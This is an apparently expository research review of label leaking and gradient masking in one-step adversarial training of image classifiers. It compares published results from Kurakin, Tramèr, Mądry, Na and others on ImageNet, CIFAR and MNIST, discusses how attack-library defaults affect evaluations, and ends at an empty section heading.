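Adversarial training encourages a loss curve that rises and then falls along the FGSM direction. Training with a fixed ε lowers the loss at the end of the FGSM step but does not directly lower it at the points in between. Kurakin and colleagues drew ε at random, which places some training images at intermediate points, but that may not remove the peak. Lu also drew ε at random and plotted the trained network's loss along the FGSM direction. The loss rose to a peak, then fell below its starting value by ε = 6. Lu pointed out that an iterative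 attack could stop at the peak.

### The same effect on CIFAR-10

That plot came from a 110-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, which Lu trained on CIFAR-10 with true-label FGSM. Lu replaced half of each batch with attacked images and drew ε from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12, discarding negative values. The network misclassified 7.88% of clean validation images but 5.19% of images attacked at ε = 6, so the attack corrected at least a third of the clean errors. This was one run, and Lu carefully tuned its learning rate and momentum while trying to reproduce the effect. The post is undated but probably from 2017, because Lu wrote that nobody had yet tried this on CIFAR-10, and *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* reported the effect there in August 2017.

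Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, trained a smaller ResNet with each kind of label. The two networks were baselines for their main subject, whether robustness carries over from one dataset to another.

| Experiment | Layers | Attack in training | Test ε | Clean | FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu | 110 | FGSM, true label | 6 | 92.12% | 94.81% |
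| Davchev and colleagues | 56 | FGSM, true label | 8 | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Davchev and colleagues | 56 | FGSM, predicted label | 8 | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* | 110 | Least likely class | 16 | 92.3% | 95.2% |

The network trained on perturbations built from true labels was 1.1 points more accurate under FGSM than on clean data, while the one trained with predicted labels was 8.5 points less accurate. Davchev and colleagues do not specify which label their test attacks used for each network, so this comparison shows the effect of the training label only if both networks faced the same attack. Under PGD, accuracy was 0.2% for the network trained with true labels and 13.5% for the one trained with predicted labels.

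The *Cascade* network in the last row trained on one-step perturbations made without the true label, so they could not have taught it to link perturbation patterns to labels beyond what the images already revealed. It still scored 2.9 points higher on FGSM images made with true labels than on clean images. As in the sine example, the evaluator supplied the label, and a suitably curved score would be enough to turn it into correct answers. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* also found that the gradient at a least-likely-class image closely resembles the gradient at the matching FGSM image, which may be why training on one attack affects the response to the other.

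The step size also mattered. At ε = 2, FGSM reduced that network's accuracy to 86.0%, well below the clean level, as would be expected if a short step stops near the peak of the loss and a long one goes past it. At ε = 16, accuracy was 90.7% under the least-likely-class attack and 95.2% under FGSM. By the 2016 definition, at least 4.5% of the test labels leaked if the two attacks are otherwise equally strong.

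## The 2016 remedy: building perturbations without the true label

Kurakin and colleagues concluded from label leaking that one-step perturbations should not depend on the true label. For testing a network, they recommended FGSM with the predicted label, or an attack that changes the network's whole output distribution as much as possible. For training, they recommended a one-step attack towards the least likely class or a random class. Training needs a different attack because, in their experiments, training with predicted-label FGSM barely improved on ordinary training.

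### Testing with the predicted label

Predicted-label FGSM differs from true-label FGSM only on images that the network gets wrong. On those, true-label FGSM is designed to push the image further from the correct class, while predicted-label FGSM pushes it away from the wrong class the network predicted, possibly into the correct one.

Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph of a wolf as a husky. To keep the arithmetic short, let the network have three classes, three input pixels and logits that are linear in those pixels, and let ε = 8.

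| | Husky | Wolf | Fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient of logit at pixel 1 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Gradient of logit at pixel 2 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradient of logit at pixel 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Clean logit | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Clean probability | 51.2% | 41.9% | 6.9% |
| Probability after FGSM with the true label (wolf) | 71.6% | 22.4% | 6.0% |
| Probability after FGSM with the predicted label (husky) | 29.8% | 63.7% | 6.5% |

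With the true label, FGSM changes the pixels by +8, −8 and −8, and the network becomes more confident in its mistake. Using the predicted label instead reverses all three signs, and the network then gives the right answer.

This makes the predicted-label attack weaker against an ordinary network. Suppose a network classifies 77 of 100 images correctly, and FGSM makes it misclassify 40 of those, whichever label the attack uses. If the 23 images it already got wrong stay wrong under the true-label attack, accuracy is 37%. If the predicted-label attack corrects 5 of them, accuracy is 42%, and the network looks slightly more robust than it is.

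An evaluator can avoid this by counting an attacked image as correct only if the network also classifies the clean version correctly. Kurakin and colleagues come close to this in their definitions, where they say they are usually interested only in misclassified attacked images whose clean versions the network gets right. But their accuracy tables count every image. If they had left out the clean errors, each network would have scored the same under both versions of FGSM.

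Using the predicted label would probably have removed the absurd part of the ImageNet result, accuracy above the clean level, but left most of the apparent robustness. At ε = 8, the FGSM-trained network classified at least 65.3% of the photographs correctly both before and after perturbation. Predicted-label FGSM produces the same images for those photographs, so the network would score at least 65.3% under it too. If the network was identifying the class from the perturbation, it would also have repeated the mistakes it made on clean photographs, so its accuracy could not have exceeded the clean level of 76.6%. An ordinary network scored 37.9% under true-label FGSM at the same ε. An evaluator who followed the 2016 advice would therefore probably still have concluded that the defence worked.

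The reason is that the perturbation still indicates the true class on every image the network already classifies correctly. By the information argument, a predicted-label perturbation cannot add any information about the class beyond what the clean image reveals. But it can encode the network's own prediction, and a network that follows the perturbation will then keep that prediction. This happened with the sine-shaped score, where the predicted-label attack changed none of the predictions, while an iterative attack made all of them wrong.

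Withholding the true label from the attack does not make the test more realistic either, since someone who alters a photograph of a wolf to fool a classifier usually knows that it shows a wolf. Using the predicted label corrects a fault in one-step attacks. Evaluators who use a strong iterative attack have less need of it, because Kurakin and colleagues found no label leaking with iterative methods.

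### Comparing whole output distributions

The other test that Kurakin and colleagues recommended uses no single label. The attacker looks for the perturbation η that maximises the cross-entropy between the network's output on the clean image and its output on the altered one:

H(η) = −Σₖ pₖ(x) · log pₖ(x + η)

This is the ordinary classification loss with the network's own clean probabilities in place of the label. The idea comes from virtual adversarial training, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues had presented earlier in 2016. They wrote the same objective as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

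D(η) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · log [ pₖ(x) / pₖ(x + η) ]

The two differ only by the entropy of the clean output, which does not depend on η, so the same perturbation maximises both.

An attacker cannot simply apply FGSM to this objective. Its gradient with respect to η is

∇H(η) = Σₖ (pₖ(x + η) − pₖ(x)) · ∇zₖ(x + η),

and at η = 0 every bracket is zero. The divergence is at its minimum when the two images are the same, so the clean image gives no indication of which way to go.

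Miyato and colleagues avoid this problem by using curvature instead of slope. They take a tiny step in a random direction, compute the gradient of D there, and use that gradient as the new direction. Each iteration brings the direction closer to the one in which the output changes fastest, though they found that one was usually enough. They then take a step of the full permitted size in that direction. Training adds the divergence at the resulting point to the ordinary loss as a penalty. The penalty needs no labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

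The objective increases with any change in the output, including greater confidence. If a two-class network gives its answer a probability of 0.7, lowering that to 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.022, while raising it to 0.8 gives 0.028. An attacker limited to small changes might therefore make the network more certain of a correct answer. Larger steps favour the harmful direction, because the divergence grows without limit as the probability of the original answer approaches zero.

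Kurakin and colleagues did not include this method among the one-step attacks they compared. Their nearest equivalent, which they called "fast entropy", takes one step in the direction that makes the network's output less certain.

### Training without the true label

The appendix to the 2016 paper compares several one-step attacks as training methods. Kurakin and colleagues trained a separate Inception v3 network on each attack for 90,000 steps and tested the networks with true-label FGSM.

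| Attack used in training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
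| Fast entropy | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |

Kurakin and colleagues dismissed the 85.3% as an artefact of label leaking and recommended the random-class and least-likely-class attacks, which gave good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Random signs, which move every pixel up or down at random by the full ε, did not help.

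Predicted-label training gained only three points over no adversarial training at ε = 8. With 50,000 test images, the margin of error is about 0.4 points, so the gain is probably not due to the choice of test images. But that margin does not cover differences between training runs, and the table has one run per method.

Kurakin and colleagues do not explain this result. They write that training on any one of these single-step methods is enough to gain robustness to all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the 40.9% figure.

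Any explanation is therefore conjecture. True-label FGSM perturbations depend on the correct class, so a network can lower its loss by learning to infer the class from the perturbation. Predicted-label perturbations depend only on the class the network already predicts, right or wrong, so it gains nothing by learning to decode them. This could explain why predicted-label training did not reach 85.3%, but not why it fell so far short of the 76% achieved with the random-class and least-likely-class attacks, which also do not use the true label.

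The predicted-label attack may have been too weak for training, since it pushes some misclassified images towards the correct answer. But this can be only a small part of the explanation, because late in training the network probably classified most of its training images correctly, and on those the attack is the same as true-label FGSM. Alternatively, something particular to this run or to ImageNet may have been responsible.

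Training with the two recommended attacks, which don't use the true label, is not enough to make a true-label one-step test trustworthy. At ε = 8, the network trained on random classes scored 76.5% on attacked photographs and 76.4% on clean ones, and the least-likely-class network scored 76.2% and 76.3%. An attack that changes every pixel by 8 should noticeably lower accuracy. Both networks' accuracy under attack also rises by more than three points between ε = 2 and ε = 8. Neither network was trained on perturbations built from true labels, but the evaluators used true labels to test them, contrary to their own advice. On CIFAR-10, the least-likely-class network in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* even scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

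The appendix also includes two methods that use the true label but add the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed size, instead of its sign. They seem to have done badly, with 26.4% and 30.9% at ε = 8, but Kurakin and colleagues tested them with the least-likely-class attack, so the scores are not comparable with the rest. One of the two may have changed the images too little for its use of the true label to matter. Its formula gives the whole perturbation a length of ε, and a length of 8 spread over the 268,203 pixel values of an Inception v3 input is a typical change of about 0.015 per value.

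### Random targets and clean accuracy

The FGSM-trained network also had the lowest clean accuracy in the 2016 comparison, at 74.9%, against 76.4% for the random-class network. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2020) reports a similar difference for ResNet-50 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on 10,000 images. Clean accuracy was 73.3% with ordinary training, 65.8% with true-label FGSM and 68.3% with FGSM towards a random class.

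One possible reason is that a network that can infer the class from the perturbation learns less from the content of those images. Neither paper tests this. Laugros and colleagues list preventing label leaking as an advantage of targeted attacks, but they compare these networks only on clean images, so their experiment does not show whether leaking occurred.

A randomly chosen target can still be the true label. Laugros and colleagues draw the target uniformly from all 100 classes, so they perturb about one image in 100 towards its true class. The rate would be one in 1,000 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and one in ten with the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

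Their own method takes the idea in an unexpected direction by telling the network which class the perturbation aimed at. The training label becomes a mixture,

y_adv = (1 − ε) · y_true + ε · y_target,

with ε on the 0 to 1 scale and never above 0.025. At ε = 0.02 the network should give 98% to the true class and 2% to the target. This rewards the network for detecting the target in the perturbation, which is close to the skill behind label leaking, except that the target says almost nothing about the correct answer. Clean accuracy rose to 69.4%. Softening the labels by the same amount without naming the target gave 67.1%, so Laugros and colleagues credit the information about the target.

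The resulting network did much better against attacks that resembled those used in its training. At ε = 0.04 (about 10 out of 255), it kept 74% of its clean accuracy under a ten-step attack towards the least likely class, compared with 10% under ordinary PGD of the same size.

### The case for keeping the true label

Vivek B.S. and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science did not accept the advice about training. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, they argued that adversarial training needs the strongest attack available, and that true-label FGSM is stronger than the least-likely-class and random-class attacks. They therefore used true-label FGSM in all their training.

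They devised their own method to compare the attacks. During training they saved a copy of the network after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and after every five training steps on MNIST. They then attacked the final network with perturbations computed on each saved copy, at several values of ε. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained on each of the three attacks. In their plots, true-label FGSM lowered accuracy the most in every case.

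This is reasonable evidence about the strength of the attacks on those datasets, but it does not carry over to ImageNet. When Kurakin and colleagues tested ordinary networks on ImageNet, the least-likely-class attack did more damage than FGSM, although they ran the two attacks on different networks. An attack's strength also does not show whether it leaks labels. A network learns to exploit perturbations computed from its own current weights, and most of the perturbations in these plots came from earlier copies with different weights. The final network may be able to infer labels from its own perturbations and still misclassify images perturbed using the earlier copies.

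The plots do show something of that kind. An FGSM-trained network did much worse against perturbations from its early copies than against those from its late ones. Vivek and colleagues concluded that such a network does not become robust but learns to generate weaker attacks against itself. They proposed to train on perturbations from both the current network and earlier copies, saving a new copy whenever the training loss had fallen by 0.2 and stopping once it was below 0.5. They judged the result by worst-case accuracy, the final network's lowest score against perturbations from any saved copy:

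| Dataset | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 38.15% | 20.84% | 12.2% | 9.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 87.08% | 79.25% | 56.09% | 22.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM with earlier copies | 89.46% | 85.89% | 79.28% | 60.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 20.81% | 11.58% | 7.09% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 70.04% | 62.34% | 44.04% | 18.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM with earlier copies | 70.84% | 66.5% | 65.43% | 67.41% |

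The last row fits poorly with their position, because the worst-case accuracy of their own method on CIFAR-100 rises from 65.43% at ε = 8 to 67.41% at ε = 16. This counts as label leaking under their looser definition, which is accuracy that rises with ε. We can't tell whether it also counts under the 2016 definition, because the table has no results for a label-free attack.

### What attack libraries do by default

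Most researchers call FGSM from a library instead of writing it themselves, so the library's default determines which label many of them use. In CleverHans' *attacks module*, part of an early open-source collection of attacks, the label is optional. If the caller supplies none, the library uses the model's prediction "to avoid the 'label leaking' effect", according to the documentation, which links to the 2016 paper. The source code runs the model on the clean images, takes the class with the highest probability as the label, and holds that label constant while computing the gradient.

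The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another widely used collection, has the same default, explained in almost the same words. It applies the rule to PGD as well as FGSM, even though Kurakin and colleagues reported that leaking disappears with iterative attacks. It can also draw ε at random from a truncated normal distribution, as they did in training, with a note that nobody has tested how well this works with PGD.

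Other libraries leave the choice of label to the user. The FGSM function in Torchattacks requires labels and has no fallback to the model's predictions. Its usage example passes in images and labels together, so an evaluator who follows it with a standard dataset will attack with true labels. The attacks in Foolbox's older *Gradient-based attacks* documentation also take class labels from the caller. Foolbox's current attack list includes a virtual adversarial attack, described as a second-order attack on the logits.

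Two evaluators can therefore run "FGSM at ε = 8" on the same network and get different scores without either making a mistake. The difference comes entirely from clean images that the network misclassifies. It is small for a network with few clean errors, but could be more than 10 points for a network like the one Kurakin and colleagues trained on ImageNet with FGSM.

The defaults also make it easy to train with the method meant for testing. The 2016 advice was to use the predicted label for testing, but a programmer who writes an adversarial training loop around the default FGSM in CleverHans or the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox will train on predicted-label perturbations. In the 2016 comparison, training this way raised accuracy under attack from 37.9% to only 40.9%. To follow the advice for training, the programmer has to choose the least likely class or a random class and pass it to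 the library as a target.

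## 2017: one-step training still hides the model's weakness

Kurakin and colleagues trained the main ImageNet network in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* on the one-step least-likely-class attack, following the paper's advice on labels. It scored 77.6% on clean photographs and 73.9% under the same attack at ε = 16, where an ordinary Inception v3 scored 29.5%. These results look healthy because accuracy under attack is a few points below clean accuracy at every ε.

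They then ran the iterative version of the attack, which takes 20 steps of size 1 at ε = 16.

| Network and attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained, one-step attack | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Adversarially trained, iterative attack | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, iterative attack | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against the iterative attack by about six percentage points at ε = 2 and by less than one at ε = 16. When the iterative attack used the true label instead, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.2% versus 25.9% at ε = 16).

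Kurakin and colleagues still expected the network to resist attackers who lack its weights, because iterative perturbations rarely carried over from one network to another. Of the images that fooled one Inception v3, a second misclassified 56% to 58% of those made with FGSM but only 13% to 15% of those made with the iterative least-likely-class attack. An attacker without the weights would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the network seemed to withstand. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, tested this expectation and found it wrong.

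### Two ways to lower the training loss

Training on a one-step attack lowers the loss only at the single point that the attack reaches. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a flexible enough network can bring that loss close to zero in two very different ways. It can become robust, so that

J(x_adv, y_true) ≈ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y_true) ≈ 0,

and no damaging perturbation exists. Or it can settle in what they call a degenerate minimum, where

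J(x_adv, y_true) ≪ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y_true).

The symbol ≪ means "is much smaller than". Suppose the robust network and the degenerate network both have a loss of 0.1 on the one-step image. For the robust network, no image within ε has a loss much above 0.1, but for the degenerate network, another image within ε might have a loss of 8. Training computes only the loss on the one-step image, so both networks look equally good.

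The degenerate outcome is possible because the same weights determine both how the network classifies an attacked image and the gradient used to build that image. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the gradient a poor guide for the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. The argument applies to any one-step attack, whichever label it uses.

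To see which outcome had occurred, they examined Kurakin and colleagues' network on 1,000 test images and measured what share of the maximum possible loss the one-step attack reaches. Nobody can compute that maximum, so they used the loss from an iterative attack instead. The one-step attack reached 19% of that loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. (They write that the attack gets "within 19%" of the optimum, but they treat the lower figure as the worse attack, so the figures must be shares.) On the larger Inception ResNet v2, adversarial training lowered the share from 17% to 8%.

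A falling share could also mean that the network had only learned to classify one-step images correctly and remained as weak as before against everything else, so Tramèr and colleagues tried the perturbations on other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the images attacked using the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those attacked using the adversarially trained one. The perturbations had become weaker even against a network that had never trained on attacked images, as expected if training had reached the degenerate minimum.

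The one-step perturbation was also less aligned with the multi-step perturbation on the adversarially trained network. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions, averaged 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. Both averages are above the roughly 0.002 that would be typical between a random pattern of signs and any fixed perturbation of an Inception v3 input, which has 268,203 values.

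The gradient's average length was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so the loss had not become flat around each image. It still rose steeply at the clean image, but it curved so sharply that the slope there was a poor predictor of the loss a full step away.

This curvature develops during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared a network's loss under FGSM with its loss under PGD while it trained on FGSM images. The two losses were similar early in training and far apart at the end.

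Tramèr and colleagues found the same decline on MNIST, where they trained with FGSM on predicted labels to avoid label leaking. The one-step attack's share of the achievable loss fell from 17% to 0% for one architecture and from 25% to 0% for another. The ImageNet result is better evidence that masking persists without the true label, because that network's training perturbations aimed at the least likely class. On MNIST, a network soon classifies almost every training digit correctly, so the attack was nearly always the same as true-label FGSM.

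### A random step before the gradient step

If the gradient is misleading only very close to the clean image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues turned this into a new one-step attack. It first moves every pixel up or down at random by α, and then spends the rest of the budget on an FGSM step from the new position:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

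x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y_true))

With ε = 16 and α = 8, each pixel value moves by 8 in a random direction and then by 8 in the direction of the gradient's sign. About half the time the two moves are in the same direction and the value changes by 16; otherwise they cancel out. Against a linear model, the loss would rise only half as much as under plain FGSM, because the random move contributes nothing on average.

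Against real networks it did better than the plain step. The next table shows each network's error, which is the share of 10,000 attacked test images it misclassified at ε = 16. Every attack targets the least likely class.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
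| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. The plain one-step attack raises this error rate by under five percentage points, and adding a random step raises it by a further 38. The attack with the random step still computes only one gradient.

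The two-step attack computes two gradients, so it should be stronger than the attack that replaces the first gradient step with a random one. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, it was weaker. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradients near the image are "worse than random directions" for finding adversarial examples. That holds only for this network. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, the attack with two gradient steps did more damage than the one with a random first step.

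Training on the random-step attack did not produce a robust network. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images from this attack, and its accuracy was above 90% against the same attack but 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps.

### Perturbations from other networks

Perturbations built from other networks also fooled the adversarially trained Inception v3 more often than its own did. Tramèr and colleagues used the one-step least-likely-class method to build adversarial images from four other networks. Inception v3 misclassified 35.2% to 36.3% of these images, compared with 26.6% of those built from its own gradients. The highest error across a wider range of transferred attacks was 40.8%. A white-box attacker can use any of these perturbations too, so an evaluator who saw only the 26.6% would have badly overestimated the network's robustness.

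Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations because they don't depend on its weights, so it can lower its loss on the perturbed images only by classifying them correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with least-likely-class adversarial images. The source of these images varied from batch to batch between the network being trained and one of two or three fixed networks. For testing, they used five kinds of attack to generate perturbations from three networks not used in training, and recorded the worst error.

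| Inception v3 trained on | Clean error | One-step attack, own gradients | Worst transferred attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images only | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Its own perturbations | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Its own and those of two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Its own and those of three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The method reduced the worst transferred error by about seven points and raised clean error by about two. In the last row, the network's own gradients give the stronger attack, as they should. In the row above, they still give a slightly weaker one, which suggests some masking remained. The one-step attack's share of the achievable loss recovered to 13% for the network in the row above and 18% for the one in the last row, close to the 19% of an ordinary Inception v3.

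Neither network could withstand white-box attacks. Errors under the random-step and iterative attacks were about the same as for the network trained only on its own perturbations. Mądry and colleagues also said in 2017 that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way. Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only against black-box attacks. Their Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 defences in the first round of a public black-box competition in 2017, with 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy photographs, on which the network scored 97.9% without any attack.

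They then published the network, so later entrants could attack it directly. In the final round the winning defence, which removed noise from its inputs, again averaged 95.3%, but its score fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case score was 53.6%, from a defence that randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network.

### Gradients that reverse

In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, by Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on the least-likely-class attack scored 95.2% under true-label FGSM at ε = 16 and 92.3% on clean images. The degenerate minimum explains why one-step attacks fail, but not why accuracy was higher on attacked images, since an attack with no effect would leave accuracy at the clean level.

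Iterative FGSM reduced that network's accuracy to 59.4% at ε = 2 and to 9.2% at ε = 4, where the attack takes only five steps of size 1. Every change allowed at ε = 4 is also allowed at ε = 16, so the network's worst-case accuracy at ε = 16 is at most 9.2%.

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, independently found the same pattern with a different network. After training on the least-likely-class attack at ε = 8, the network scored 92.6% on clean images, 97.9% under true-label FGSM and 0.0% under a seven-step attack.

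Na and colleagues' explanation was that the gradient reverses a short distance from the image, as the slightly negative correlation they measured with the clean image's gradient suggests. After adversarial training, this correlation also fell faster along the FGSM direction than along random sign directions.

A reversal of some kind has to happen whenever FGSM lowers the loss. Let s = sign(∇J(x, y)) be the direction of the step. The loss at the end of the step is

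J(x + εs, y) = J(x, y) + ∫₀^ε s · ∇J(x + ts, y) dt.

At t = 0 the integrand is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, so the loss rises at first. If the loss ends below its starting value, the integrand must turn negative somewhere along the path. With two classes, the loss is always lower at the end when the prediction changes from wrong to right, and with more classes it nearly always is. So when FGSM corrects a misclassified image, the slope of the loss has almost certainly reversed along the step, whichever labels the network trained on.

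The reversal, in which the loss rises and then falls again, is largely compatible with the degenerate minimum explanation. The reversal describes the shape of the loss but not why training produces it. The degenerate minimum explains why, since a loss with that shape is one way to reach the minimum.

Na and colleagues give only thin evidence for the reversal. They averaged over 128 images on a 20-layer network, while the 95.2% came from a 110-layer one, and the spread between images was large. But a slightly negative correlation can matter more than it seems. The sign pattern s for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries of +1 or −1, so its length is √3,072, or about 55. If the gradient at some point on the path has a cosine similarity of −0.05 with s, then increasing ε from there lowers the loss at a rate of 0.05 × 55 ≈ 2.8 times the gradient's length per unit of ε.

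*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that one-step attacks overshoot in FGSM training. It reports that after a network's robustness to iterative attacks suddenly collapses, a small perturbation along the FGSM direction does more harm than a large one.

Na and colleagues say that adversarial training is not gradient masking, because the network still exposes its gradient and only distorts it quickly along the direction of attack. They disagree with Tramèr and colleagues mostly about what the term means. The gradients in the ImageNet network had not vanished either, and a gradient that misleads the attacker a short way from the image counts as masking in the usual sense.

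The two accounts are therefore compatible. Accuracy above the clean level always means that the search for a damaging perturbation has failed, but the search can also fail when accuracy stays below that level. Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class network scored 73.9% under the one-step attack, below its clean accuracy, but only 1.5% under the iterative attack. Wang and Zhang similarly describe label leaking as a shortcut to the degenerate minimum and gradient masking as the more general problem.

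Each account explains some facts that the other does not. The reversal explains how scores can exceed the clean level without any training on true labels, since the evaluator supplies the label when running the test, as in the sine example. It does not explain why perturbations from other networks succeed. For them to succeed, adversarial examples must remain elsewhere in the permitted range, as in the inequality for the degenerate minimum.

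Na and colleagues also weakened the case for indirect robustness. They trained pairs of 20-layer networks from different starting weights and attacked one with iterative adversarial images made on the other at ε = 16. An adversarially trained network classified 55.8% of the images correctly when they were made on an ordinary network, but only 28.5% when they were made on another adversarially trained network. An attacker who knows how a network was trained can therefore train a similar one and use it to make images that attack the original.

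Their own defence, cascade adversarial training, uses this by adding iterative images from an already defended network to the training data. It raised accuracy under iterative FGSM at ε = 4 from 9.2% to 33.4%, compared with 21.1% for ensemble adversarial training, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.3%. Both methods also removed the suspicious result, lowering accuracy under true-label FGSM at ε = 16 from 95.2% to 66.7% with cascade training and 72.9% with ensemble training. A network can therefore score below its clean accuracy on true-label FGSM images and still fail on most images under a modest iterative attack.

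### What Mądry and colleagues called label leaking

Mądry and colleagues use the term label leaking more loosely than the 2016 definition, for networks that overfit to FGSM images. All the attacks in their published comparison of these networks use the true label, so it cannot show how many labels leaked in the 2016 sense. It does show how complete the failure was. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, their accuracies were:

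| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

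The FGSM-trained networks lost about five percentage points of clean accuracy and did slightly worse than ordinary networks against PGD. Mądry and colleagues limit this finding to large ε. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear across the permitted range, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

The random-step attack did not expose the weakness either. It lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on the simple FGSM-trained network and by 0.1 points on the wide one, though it had added 38 points of error on ImageNet. The misleading region in these networks is probably too large for a small random step to escape. On the PGD-trained networks, the random step made the attack weaker, as the linear calculation predicts.

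Training on an iterative attack may not rule out a degenerate minimum. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked a PGD-trained MNIST network with perturbations limited by their total length instead of by the change to each pixel. The network's accuracy was 92.8% under PGD and 0.0% under an attack that also used curvature. They attribute the failure to a degenerate minimum, but they describe a flat loss, whereas Tramèr and colleagues found a steep and curved one. Li and colleagues also saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10.

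True-label FGSM perturbations contain the label, unlike those from the least-likely-class attack, and a network trained on them can come to depend on it. Wang and Zhang's network, trained only on FGSM images, reached 99.1% accuracy on FGSM images but only 55.2% on clean ones. A network that had learned to recognise the pictures should not do this much worse without the perturbation, even if its loss were curved. The size of the gap may be peculiar to that run, however, since Mądry and colleagues' wide network kept 90.3% clean accuracy after FGSM training at the same ε.

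Mądry and colleagues also built FGSM images on one FGSM-trained network and tested them on a second that had started from different random weights. In all four pairings of simple and wide networks, the second network scored between 90.2% and 93.6%, two to three points above the clean accuracy for its type. A perturbation that was only weak would have left accuracy at or below the clean level, so the perturbation apparently contained a hint that both networks had learned to use. An ordinary simple network scored 74.0% on images from the simple FGSM-trained network, against 92.7% on clean images, so the hint helps only networks that trained on such perturbations.

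Na and colleagues provide the nearest comparison for networks trained without true labels. Their 20-layer networks, trained on the least-likely-class attack, scored 82.7% on each other's FGSM images at ε = 16. Their clean accuracy was probably higher, since a 110-layer network trained the same way reached 92.3% on clean images. The comparison is rough because the ε is larger and the architecture is different, but the result fits the idea that this hint carries over between networks only when the training perturbations contain the true label.

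## 2018 to 2020: defences built to avoid label leaking, and how they were re-tested

Jianyu Wang and Haichao Zhang, then at Baidu, found that plain one-step training failed on CIFAR-10 with both FGSM and the least-likely-class attack. They wanted to keep the speed of one-step training, so in 2018 they redesigned the attack and the training label together and called the result bilateral adversarial training. In 2019 they proposed feature scattering, a defence that builds perturbations without using labels. In both papers they name label leaking as a problem to avoid.

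### Bilateral adversarial training

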